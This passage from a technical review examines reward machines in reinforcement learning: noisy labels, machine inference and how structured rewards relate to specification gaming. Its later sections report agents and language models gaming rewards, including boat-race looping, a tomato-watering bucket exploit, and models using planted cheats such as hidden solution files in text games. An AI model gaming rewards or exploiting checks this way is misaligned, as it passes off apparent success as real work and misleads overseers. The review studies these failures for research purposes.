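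These tests favour RM-VLM because its calculation assumes that labelling errors are independent, and the random flips are. But a vision-language model that misreads one image is likely to misread the next if the scene has barely changed.

### Noisy sensors in Prob-IRM

Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended in 2026, learns reward machines from noisy episodes and also lets agents act with noisy sensors. It takes into account how rare each event is. In the office grid, two of the 108 cells have coffee. If a sensor that is 99% accurate detects coffee, the probability that the agent has really reached coffee is

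(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Most cells have no coffee, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false detections relative to real ones. The belief then becomes 0.35 for "No coffee" and 0.65 for "Has coffee".

Prob-IRM uses independent updating, and its policy receives the belief as an input. The agent's reward is the increase in the belief that it has completed the task, minus any increase in the belief that it has failed. Shaping works the same way, using the average potential under the belief.

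Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in the office grid and three in the water world. The sensor for the first event (or the first two, when either could come first) was noisy, so a detection was correct only 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM solved all six tasks at 90%. At 80%, it had trouble only with visiting four locations in order, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA, a method that assumes its sensors are correct, did well on five of the tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. ISA also learns its reward machine from the false labels, so not all of that drop comes from tracking errors.

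Independent updating can cause errors even when the sensors detect nothing. With the 99% accurate coffee sensor, each step without a detection still leaves a 0.02% chance that the agent has reached coffee. If the agent stands on an empty cell for 500 steps, the belief in "Has coffee" rises to about 9%.

When Parac and colleagues made all the sensors for the coffee task noisy, this effect was strong enough to end episodes early. Their program stops an episode once the belief in the terminal states reaches 0.5. The handwritten machine allows an agent to get coffee and reach the office in the same step, so at each step a little belief moved straight from the initial state to "Delivered". The machine that Prob-IRM learned slowed this movement, and agents using it did better than agents using the handwritten one.

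In another test, simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated sensors. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is at most 1, was 0.95 for mail but 0.59 for decorations. Even agents with the handwritten machine settled on suboptimal policies.

### Perceived and actual reward

The agents in Li and colleagues' 2024 paper trained on true rewards, so wrong labels could mislead them only about the machine state. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, RM-VLM and Prob-IRM, the labels also determine the reward. An agent can then increase its reward by doing the task or by going where wrong labels give it reward, and the learning algorithm reinforces both in the same way.

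Suppose the detector in the three-object grid is correct on every cell except (3, 3), an empty cell that it labels "blue". It is then right on 98.4% of cells. The real tour takes 11 moves, for a return of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But the agent can instead go up to (3, 3), then to red, then to green, which takes eight moves. The machine gives a reward of 1 at the end, so the perceived return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, while the actual return is 0. The best policy for the perceived reward therefore goes to the mislabelled cell and never visits blue.

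A detector's accuracy on recorded data can therefore be misleading. An agent that moves at random would rarely visit (3, 3), but a trained agent would go there in every episode.

Ground-Compose-Reinforce (Li and colleagues) checks for this problem by plotting both the reward the agent computed for itself and the reward according to the true labels. In GeoGrid the two were nearly identical. In the robot environment they matched less closely, but training on the agent's computed reward still improved the true reward on every task.

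One of the baselines was a recurrent network that predicted rewards for whole tasks instead of labelling separate propositions. In the robot environment, it predicted large rewards for policies whose actual return was close to zero. A lack of successful examples does not fully explain this, because about 22% of the recorded episodes completed the task of uncovering and lifting the green box, yet the agent trained on the network's predictions still scored 0 on that task.

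The value functions used for shaping are another possible source of error. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), includes the discount factor γ. Li and colleagues left γ out of this term in their experiments because the agents learned much better without it, so an inaccurate value function could in principle have changed which policy was best.

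The agents in RM-VLM's main experiments had less opportunity to exploit wrong labels because they learned from recorded episodes and could not discover new errors. They could still learn to pursue false rewards in the recordings. The agents that practised in GeoGrid could have found new errors, but the small labelling network there made almost none.

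## Where does the machine come from if nobody writes it by hand?

A designer has to know the structure of a task to write a reward machine for it. If nobody does, an algorithm may be able to infer the machine from data, or a language model may be able to write it from an instruction. Most of these methods still need a labelling function to recognise events, because they learn only how events change the machine's state.

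### Three machines that fit the same episodes

Suppose an agent is learning an unknown task that involves a red and a green object. In every episode so far, it has reached red first and received nothing, then reached green and received a reward of 1. At least three machines fit this experience.

| Task | States, counting "Done" | Rewards for red, then green | Rewards for green, then red |
|---|---|---|---|
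| Reach green | 2 | 0, 1 | 1, and the episode ends |
| Red, then green | 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both, in any order | 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

A single episode with green first and then red would show which machine is correct, while even a thousand more episodes with red first would not narrow the choice. Choosing the smallest machine does not help either, because that machine is "reach green", which is wrong if the real task is one of the other two.

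An optimal agent's behaviour may not show whether a task has to be done in a particular order. In the three-object grid, an agent that starts at (3, 2) is one step from red and four from green. The fastest way to visit both is to go to red first, so an optimal agent behaves the same way whether or not the order matters. From (6, 2), it would go to green first and finish in six moves if any order is allowed, but it would need nine moves if red has to come first.

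Sometimes no episode can distinguish between the machines, for example if green is behind a door that opens only after the agent has visited red. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that several machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on label sequences that the environment does not allow. The choice between them can affect the reward only if somebody removes the door or reuses the machine in another environment.

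### Learning from rewards

One approach is to try the missing sequences deliberately. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, adapted L*, a classic algorithm for learning finite-state machines through two kinds of query. In a membership query, the agent asks which rewards follow a particular sequence of events and finds out by acting the sequence out. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample.

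L* compares what can happen after each event, so it queries "green, red" even if no good policy would visit green first. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of machine states, the number of events and the length of the longest counterexample.

This efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The agent must already know the environment's transition probabilities, have correct labels, and be able to restart at any time. There is also usually no teacher who can check a whole machine. A finite set of test sequences can replace the teacher, but it is guaranteed to find every error only if the number of machine states has a known upper limit. Otherwise, a longer sequence could always reveal another state.

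Xu and colleagues' algorithm, JIRP, learns the machine and the policy together, without queries. It repeats these steps:

1. The agent practises with the current machine, using the QRM algorithm.
2. If the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's predictions, the algorithm stores the episode as a counterexample.
3. The algorithm finds the smallest machine that fits all the stored episodes, and the agent continues with that one.

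To find the smallest machine, JIRP builds a logical formula that has a solution only if some machine with k states fits the data. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until a solver finds a solution. Deciding whether a machine of a given size fits is NP-complete, so the search can take a very long time for large machines. Faster heuristics exist, but JIRP's guarantee assumes that it finds the smallest machine.

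Suppose the real task is to visit red and green in any order, and JIRP starts from the red-first episodes. Its first machine is "reach green". The agent goes straight to green and receives 0 instead of the predicted 1, so JIRP revises the machine. The next one might be "red, then green". The agent then goes to red first, and every reward matches the prediction, so JIRP doesn't revise the machine again.

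The agent can then discover the mistake only if it reaches green first by accident. If it starts at (3, 2) and takes a random action 10% of the time, it moves right, against its policy, with probability 0.025 per step. Four such moves in a row happen in about one episode in 2.6 million. Discovery is much more likely early in training, before the agent has settled on a policy.

Xu and colleagues proved that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough, because random exploration eventually produces the informative sequences. The theorem does not guarantee that this will happen soon.

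In one experiment, a car had to drive across a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at each junction on an ordinary road but never stopping on a priority road. The only reward came at the end of the episode. JIRP learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two baselines still received almost no reward after up to two million. In an office and a Minecraft-like world, the baselines reached only 60% of the optimal reward in the time JIRP took to learn an optimal policy.

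A person who partly knows what earns a reward can narrow the search for a machine. In Neider, Gaglione and colleagues' *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, the user describes which event sequences might earn a positive reward, and the algorithm considers only machines consistent with that description. The advice "no reward before the agent has visited both colours" would exclude "reach green" from the start, but would leave the order open.

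The algorithm discards advice that an episode contradicts, so it is still guaranteed to eventually find an optimal policy even if the advice is bad. Well-chosen advice reduced the computation time for learning the reward function by up to a factor of 100.

### A learned machine as memory

When part of the environment is hidden, a machine that predicts every reward can still be useless as a memory. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms connected by a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again, but it sees only the room it is in.

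A machine with one state can give the correct rewards, 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, but it does not record whether there is a cookie or which rooms the agent has checked. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore search for a machine that makes the next label as predictable as possible.

For a machine state u and a current label l, let N(u, l) be the set of labels that came next at least once in the recorded episodes. The search minimises this sum over all recorded steps, with a limit on the number of machine states:

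Σ log |N(u, l)|

Here |N(u, l)| is the number of labels in the set. The sum measures how badly a predictor would do if it treated every label in the set as equally likely.

Suppose the agent is in the hallway. Without memory, six labels could come next: the hallway, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms, each with or without a cookie. The penalty is log 6 ≈ 1.79. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the green room, four possibilities remain and the penalty falls to log 4 ≈ 1.39.

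The best machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in green, and a cookie in blue. If the agent presses the button and then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to "cookie in green".

Three states would be enough for an optimal policy, because the agent could always check blue first and then green. But to rank machines by the reward they make possible, the algorithm would have to find an optimal policy for each one, which seems to require too much computation to be practical.

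The search changes one transition at a time and keeps the best machine it finds. The first version, from 2019, used tabu search, which avoids machines it has recently tried. Local search with restarts later found better machines more consistently. If the agent observes a label that the current machine ruled out, the algorithm adds the episode to its data and searches again.

In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues tested this in the cookie environment and two others with the same rooms. In one of those two, the agent must find two keys but can carry only one at a time. Agents began with 200,000 random steps and could learn machines with up to ten states. Their median reward over 30 runs was far above the best result of any of the four baselines, three of which had recurrent memory. The baselines made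 little progress even after five million steps.

Agents that also used counterfactual experiences learned faster but less stably. A step that happened in one machine state may be impossible in another, so the algorithm reuses a step only in states where the learned machine allows it.

A machine is "perfect" if knowing the full history would not improve its predictions of the next observation and reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that a perfect machine exists if the agent can have only finitely many beliefs about the hidden state. With unlimited data and an exploration policy that tries every action, a perfect machine within the size limit achieves the lowest possible sum.

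But an imperfect machine could tie with it, because the sum counts the possible labels and ignores how likely each one is. If one button usually put the cookie in the green room and another usually put it in the blue room, a machine that recorded which button the agent had pressed would score no better than one that didn't.

The sum also leaves out rewards unless the labels include them. In the three-object grid, the next colour the agent can reach does not depend on which objects it has already visited. A one-state machine therefore predicts the labels as well as the eight-state machine that records visits, so the search has no basis for choosing the larger one. Adding a proposition for "just received a reward" would fix this.

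### Learning from noisy events

When the labelling function is noisy, a correct machine can appear to contradict an episode. An algorithm that has to fit every episode may then add states just to explain sensor errors. Prob-IRM, a method for noisy sensors by Parac and colleagues, does not have to explain every example.

The algorithm takes as input a probability for each event at each step, along with correct information about whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither. From each episode, it draws ten event sequences that might have happened. Suppose an agent has successfully delivered coffee, and the sensor gives a 0.9 probability that the agent collected the coffee and a probability of 1 that it reached the office. About nine of the ten sequences will be "coffee, office", and one will be just "office".

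Prob-IRM then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Here, the rules are the machine's transitions. The search minimises the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they fail to explain, and the penalty is larger for sequences that occur more often.

In the coffee task, the machine "coffee, then office" incurs a small penalty for not matching the odd sequence. A machine that accepted "office" alone would not match any of the episodes in which the agent walked through the office without coffee and the task continued.

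To make the search easier, the algorithm removes empty labels and then merges identical neighbours, so "red, empty, red" becomes "red". Visiting red twice in a row then looks the same as visiting it once, so Prob-IRM could not learn a task that depends on the difference.

An agent that follows one machine mostly produces episodes along a single good route. To compensate, Prob-IRM generates extra examples from the machine itself, so that alternative routes already in the machine do not disappear when the agent stops using them. These examples cannot add an order that the machine lacks. If the machine is "red, then green", only a real episode with green first can show that the order does not matter.

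Two of Prob-IRM's six test tasks could be completed in more than one order. One required coffee and mail in either order, and the other required red before green, with blue at any point. On both tasks, agents with learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones.

When sensors were 80% accurate, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. At that accuracy, three detections in a row are all correct 51% of the time and five are all correct 33% of the time, so successful examples without sensor errors become rare as tasks get longer.

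### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to assign numbers to them. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, a version of L* in which the teacher states which of two event sequences is better, or that they are equally good. For example, the teacher can show that order matters by preferring "red, green" to "green, red", or that it doesn't by rating them equal.

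L* keeps a table of observed values. REMAP fills this table with unknowns instead, and merges two unknowns when the teacher rates their sequences as equal. Once the table determines the transitions, a constraint solver chooses values that fit the teacher's ranking of the sequences. The teacher then checks the proposed machine.

Comparisons show the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same ranking as 0, 1 and 100. But an agent choosing between a certain reward of 1 and a 10% chance of the highest reward should take the certain reward if the highest is 2 and the gamble if it is 100. In their analysis, Hsiung and colleagues assume that the teacher supplies the true value of each counterexample as well as the comparisons.

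Under that assumption, and if the teacher can check machines exactly, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine after a polynomial number of queries. If the teacher checks randomly sampled sequences instead, then with high probability the machine is approximately correct, meaning it is rarely wrong on sequences drawn from the same distribution. It could still be wrong about green-first sequences if the samples rarely include them. The method also needs a teacher with consistent preferences, which real people may not have.

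### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration shows an agent's actions but not its rewards. We can still learn something about the machine from the actions, because if an agent acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. On the 11-move tour, for example, the agent leaves (3, 2) in different directions before and after visiting red, so its machine must be in a different state each time.

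An earlier method applied this idea to agents with known labels. It first used a logical solver to find the machine's transitions, then inferred rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed the need for labels. Its solver chooses a label for each environment state at the same time as the transitions. It requires a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of machine states, and the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action after each history.

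They proved that histories longer than |S| × u² steps add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. For the three-object grid with at most eight machine states, the bound is 64 × 8² = 4,096 steps. No dataset could contain every history of that length, so they also developed an active version that requests extensions of particular trajectories.

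The result is only guaranteed to be policy-equivalent to the original, meaning that an optimal agent would behave identically with either machine after every possible history. This would be enough to separate "red, then green" from "both, in any order". Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent gets a bonus for acting randomly, so it sometimes reaches green first. After then reaching red, it would be finished if the task were "both, in any order", but would head back to green if the task were "red, then green". Recordings of a perfectly efficient agent that always starts at (3, 2) would not contain such a history.

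*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) infers machines from camera images of a simulated robot moving blocks. The method groups similar frames, assuming that subgoals appear in demonstrations more often than other scenes. Each group becomes a machine state, and the order in which the demonstrations pass through the groups determines the transitions. This works for blocks because a placed block stays visible. In the three-object grid, frames from before and after a visit to red can look the same, so they would fall into the same group.

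One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks in a fixed order. Placing three blocks in any order took six, the minimum needed to cover every transition, because there are six ways to go from one placed block to two and each demonstration shows only one of them. With ten blocks, there are 1,260 ways to go from four placed blocks to five, so the method would need at least 1,260 demonstrations.

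### Writing the machine from an instruction

A person can state in an instruction whether order matters, which a learner might otherwise need a rare episode or many demonstrations to discover. Language models can now translate clear instructions into reward machines quite reliably. Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested this step of RM-VLM on their 12 tasks, using Gemma-4-31B and making ten attempts per task. Besides the instruction, the prompts described the scene and, where relevant, its physical constraints.

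The model first had to choose propositions for each environment, then write a machine for each task. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert. The other six were malformed, for example because one label could lead to two different next states. A program can detect that kind of error. When the model received the experts' propositions, all 120 machines were equivalent to the experts' machines.

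These results depended on how the researchers prompted the model. In the successful runs, the model wrote a small machine for each part of the task, and a program combined them. If a drawer and a window each have three stages (locked, unlocked and open), the combined machine has 3 × 3 = 9 states, one for each pair of stages. It therefore covers every order in which the robot could interleave the steps, so the model doesn't have to list them.

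When the model had to write the whole machine at once, with the experts' propositions, only 87 of 120 attempts succeeded.

| Environment | Separate parts | Whole machine at once |
|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Robot scene | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| First-person room | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

In the robot scene, the model failed every attempt at three of the four tasks. Parac, Ardon and colleagues observe that all three have several valid orders. This cannot fully explain the failures, because the model wrote a correct machine every time for GeoGrid's six-object task, where the order within each colour is also free.

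The equivalence test compared the shortest event sequences that complete the task, up to a length of 15, but not the sizes of the rewards. When the model had chosen its own propositions, it also translated them into the experts' vocabulary for the comparison. In GeoGrid, for instance, it had defined one proposition for each of the six objects instead of three for colours and two for shapes.

The evidence for ARM-FM, in which a foundation model writes both the machine and the labelling code, is less direct. Creus Castanyer and colleagues' agents did well on three grid tasks, so the generated machines were good enough to guide learning. But an agent can succeed even if its machine leaves out some valid orders, as long as one of the remaining orders works. For RM-VLM, Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the generated machines with the experts' but trained their agents only on the experts' versions,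 so they didn't test whether agents could learn from the generated ones.

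## Does writing a task as a machine secure what its author meant?

An agent can earn full reward from a machine without doing what the machine's author wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the stated objective is a reward. A reward machine can prevent some specification gaming by requiring a sequence of events instead of rewarding each event separately. But the author still has to choose the right sequence, propositions and rewards.

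### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take its goal to be finishing the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned this problem into a small grid called the boat race. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives a layout in which the track is a ring of eight cells with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. The boat starts in the top left corner and should go clockwise. It gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures net clockwise progress.

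A boat that laps the track enters an arrow tile on every other step, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1, and so on. A boat that repeatedly moves onto the first arrow tile and back gets the same sequence, so the two behaviours tie at 50, and they would tie with any discount factor.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to go back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports training agents on the hidden score so that they would race properly, and notes that an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

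A reward machine can reward whole laps instead. Suppose it has four states, one for each tile the boat has to reach next: top, right, bottom and left. The machine moves to the next state only when the boat reaches the correct tile. When the boat completes the lap by reaching the left tile, the machine gives a reward of 12, the total that four arrow tiles gave before, and returns to its initial state. Each step still gives a reward of −1.

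| Behaviour over 100 steps | Original reward | Lap machine | Net clockwise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps | 50 | 44 | 100 |
| Back and forth on the top tile | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Top to left clockwise, then back the same way, repeatedly | −22 | −4 | 4 |

The last row shows a loophole in the new machine. After reaching the left tile, the boat can return to the top tile the way it came, and the machine counts this as the start of another lap. But this cycle takes 12 steps, so the step penalties cancel the reward. A lap takes eight steps and earns a net 4, so lapping is still the best policy.

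A reward that needs no memory would also work here. The hidden score is Markovian, since it adds 1 for each clockwise step and subtracts 1 for each counter-clockwise one. The original reward failed because the boat could move back off a tile without losing what it had gained by moving onto it. Leike and colleagues similarly observe that the original reward is not potential-based.

For CoastRunners, Hahn and colleagues suggest keeping the reward for targets but making it secondary to a condition that the boat eventually finishes the race.

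### Reading, testing and checking a machine

A reward machine is easier to examine than a neural network that outputs rewards. A person can read the machine's transitions, or run it on sample histories and compare the rewards with the ones they expected. A program can also check some properties for every possible history.

For example, whoever wrote the lap machine might ask whether a boat can earn the reward of 12 without ever reaching the right tile. The program removes every transition that needs the label "right" and checks which states the machine can still reach. The machine gets no further than the state where it waits for the right tile, so the boat cannot earn the 12. This check covers infinitely many histories, although the machine has only four states.

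The original reward is equivalent to a machine with one state. If the program removes the transitions for the right, bottom and left tiles, the remaining loop gives a reward of 3 for every clockwise entry to the top tile. Running this check reveals the loophole immediately, but someone has to think of running it.

Formal proofs can also rule out errors in translation. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) translate temporal logic formulas, whose propositions can be partly true, with values between 0 and 1, into machines that give rewards. They prove that at every step of a finite run, the value the machine stores equals the value of the formula. The theorem does not show that the formula describes what its author wanted.

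People are also worse at judging formulas than researchers often assume. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to read specifications for a game of capture the flag and decide, for each one, whether every plan that satisfied it would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to approve specifications, including ones that allowed their team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Presenting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

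Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. Their own experiment used logical formulas with 17 to 49 symbols, so it does not show how well people read the transition table of a small reward machine. Still, it suggests that an author should test a machine on sample histories, including ones that should fail, rather than rely on reading alone.

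### An instruction with two readings

Suppose a grid contains two red and two blue objects, and the instruction is "visit all four, red before blue". This could mean that the agent must visit both red objects before any blue one, or only that it must visit a red object first. Of the 24 possible orders, four satisfy the strict reading and 12 satisfy the loose one, so a machine written for the loose reading would accept eight orders that a machine written for the strict reading would reject.

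Each machine correctly translates one reading of the task, but checking the machine alone cannot show which reading the author meant. Asking the author whether the sample history "red circle, blue circle, red triangle, blue triangle" should earn the reward does show which one.

Temporal logic removes the ambiguity only if the author chooses the right formula. "No blue until red" expresses the loose reading, but someone who meant the strict one might still write it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study, catalogued the mistakes people make with this logic. According to Siu and colleagues, many of these mistakes appeared when people translated English into formulas, and people did better translating formulas into English.

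### A proposition that misses the point

Suppose the three objects in the grid are electricity meters, and the agent has to stand on each one for three steps to read it. The proposition "red" is true whenever the agent is on the red object. On the 11-move tour, the agent passes over each meter without stopping, and the machine gives full reward although the agent has read nothing.

The author could fix this by requiring three "red" labels in a row. But if reading a meter also required pointing a camera at it, the labels would be the same whether or not the agent did so. No machine that uses those labels could distinguish the two cases, so the author would need a new proposition for whether the camera is pointed at the meter.

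Leike and colleagues' tomato garden is a harder version of this problem. The agent should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, and its reward is the number that look watered. If it steps into a bucket, every tomato looks watered. The best policy for this reward is to stay in the bucket, and both algorithms they tested learned to exploit the bucket. A reward machine that used the proposition "all tomatoes look watered" would have the same flaw, however many states it had. This differs from a labelling error because the label would be correct, since all the tomatoes do look watered.

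### An event whose effect does not last

In the any-order machine, a visited object stays visited. This is right for visits, but it can be wrong when the task requires a result that can be undone. Suppose a robot must put a cube in a drawer and open a window, and the machine moves to "cube placed" when the cube goes in. If the cube then falls out and the robot opens the window, the machine gives the reward even though the cube is on the floor.

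The mistake is easy to make in temporal logic too. "Eventually the cube is in the drawer, and eventually the window is open" has the same form as the correct formula for the three-object task. The author needed "eventually the cube is in the drawer and the window is open", which requires both to be true at the same time.

The machine can be repaired by adding a transition back from "cube placed" when the cube leaves the drawer. This can create a new loophole if the machine gives a reward of 1 each time the cube is placed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that can put the cube in and take it out on alternate steps forever earns a return of about 5.26 by doing so, while leaving the cube in the drawer earns 1. Subtracting 1 for each removal reduces the cycle's return to about 0.53, so the robot does better by leaving the cube in the drawer.

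### Rewards that weigh outcomes badly

A reward machine can recognise every event correctly and still give the wrong amounts of reward. For example, the patrol machine's rewards favoured a risky repair over a safe detour.

An error in the reward amounts can also matter when the best policy is the intended one. In Leike and colleagues' island grid, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every step. Entering the water ends the episode, with no further penalty. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models on a text version, and several learned to head for the water. These models misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because a short episode lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering.

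Suppose an agent can drown by entering the water after three steps, for a return of −3. If it tries for the goal, it either succeeds, for a return of 45, or wanders until the episode ends after 50 steps, for a return of −50. Trying for the goal has the higher expected return only if the agent succeeds more than about 49% of the time. A skilled agent should therefore go to the goal, but an agent that is still learning may do better by drowning. A penalty of 50 for entering the water would make drowning worse than wandering.

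### Does a structured reward reduce misspecification?

Several researchers present structured rewards as a partial answer to misspecification. Donnelly and colleagues argue that their more expressive machines help by letting a designer define the task more precisely. A more expressive language does fix a reward that is wrong because the original language could not express the task. Adalat and Belardinelli add that temporal logic makes it easier to reason about an agent's goals.

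The opposing argument is that the difficulty moves into the propositions and labels. In Donnelly and colleagues' work, the designer still has to define each type of event separately. Shehab and colleagues say that writing a machine and its labelling function by hand can be "a daunting task". Leike and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward for any reasonably complex real task, and describe listing every safety constraint as laborious and brittle.

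Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments support parts of both arguments. They compared each environment's original reward with rewards from formulas whose propositions were either true or false, or graded from 0 to 1. The table gives average task completion in three safety environments, on a measure that the agents could not see.

| Environment | Original reward | True-or-false formulas | Graded formulas |
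|---|---|---|---|
| Island navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban (pushing a box) | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

In Sokoban, the agent should reach a goal without pushing a box into a position from which it cannot be moved back. Leike and colleagues' original reward does not depend on what happens to the box. The formulas include a proposition for the box and improved task completion by two or three percentage points, but whoever wrote that proposition had to know in advance that the box mattered.

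In the other two environments, the original rewards did much better. They had the highest task completion in nine of the paper's 12 environments, though sometimes by a small margin. These results depend on how easily an agent learns from a reward as well as on whether the reward describes the task. On the conveyor belt, for instance, the agent has only four or five steps to rescue a vase before it loses much of the possible reward.

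The author must also choose the weights, because the formulas specify only when each condition is true. In the island example, the paper's extended version (2025) assigns a weight of 100 to never entering the water, 50 to reaching the goal and −1 to each step. The logic does not determine whether safety should count twice as much as success.

### Learning a reward from human judgements

If a task is hard to write down, people can judge examples of behaviour instead, and a model can learn a reward from their judgements. Subramani and colleagues point out that many such reward models take a single transition as input, so using them assumes that the goal is Markovian.

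The three-cell corridor shows why this fails for a history-dependent goal. Suppose each episode consists of two trips, each from the middle to one end and back, and the task is to visit both ends. The model scores every transition and adds up the scores. Let a be its total for a trip to the left and b its total for a trip to the right.

| Trips | Correct total | Model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 2a |
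| Right, right | 0 | 2b |
| Left, right | 1 | a + b |
| Right, left | 1 | a + b |

The first two rows require a and b to be 0, which makes the last two totals 0 as well. If the four kinds of episode are equally common, the model with the smallest squared error has a = b = 1/4 and gives every episode a total of 1/2, so it has learned nothing about the task. More judgements or a larger network would not help. If the order mattered as well, the last two rows would need different totals, even though they contain the same transitions.

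Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state h to the model:

total = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), where h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

This has the same structure as a reward machine, with h in place of the machine state. But h is a list of numbers, and a recurrent network learns both how to update it and how it affects the reward. The training data include only the total reward for each trajectory, not the reward for each step.

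In one of their tasks, an agent must collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the environment state contains only the agent's position. The model without a hidden state had a mean squared error of 7.76 when predicting totals, while the three models with a hidden state had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. When the researchers plotted the hidden states of their best overall design, those from before and after collecting the key formed separate groups. A person can therefore inspect such a model to some extent, though less directly than a table of transitions.

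The agent needs the hidden state as well as the rewards. Early and colleagues found that agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, as the argument about memory predicts. Agents given both the learned rewards and the learned hidden state did nearly as well as agents given the true versions, and did better in two of the five tasks.

A program supplied the totals in these experiments, so they do not show how well the method works with people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) learns from comparisons between two pieces of behaviour instead of from totals. Its reward for a step can depend on earlier steps, and it learns how much each step counted in the judgement.

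Models that use the whole trajectory can represent the right goal, but the judgements must still distinguish that goal from the alternatives, just as episodes must when an algorithm infers a machine. Early and colleagues note that the hidden state may also capture the judge's psychology, such as a tendency to let the best moment and the ending dominate the overall impression. A model that predicts the judgements well would then reproduce this bias in the reward, a problem that a handwritten machine does not have.

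### Language-model agents

Çağatan and Zhao also gave large language models a text version of the boat race. The prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so the highest possible reward was 25 and the highest possible hidden score was 50.

| Model | Reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
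| The same, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao present GPT-5-mini as an example of reward hacking, and in the episode they show, it ends up moving back and forth between two cells. But most of the low scores are not evidence of reward hacking, because an agent that exploited the loop throughout would have earned about 25. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps helped a lot, but it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out the task from the grid.

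Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are clearer. Before training, smaller Qwen models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 in visible reward, but their hidden scores were close to 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models settled on the loop before trying a lap. But more exploration would give the models no reason to change in the boat race, because a lap earns no more than the loop.

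*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests for exploits in a wider range of tasks. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text games and plants opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program flags any use of them. Each run consisted of three games. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2% of runs included at least one hack, with a range from 8.5% to 28.5%.

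In further experiments with fewer models, hacking became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it made it less common but did not eliminate it. Once a model had hacked in one game, it nearly always hacked again in later games of the same run.

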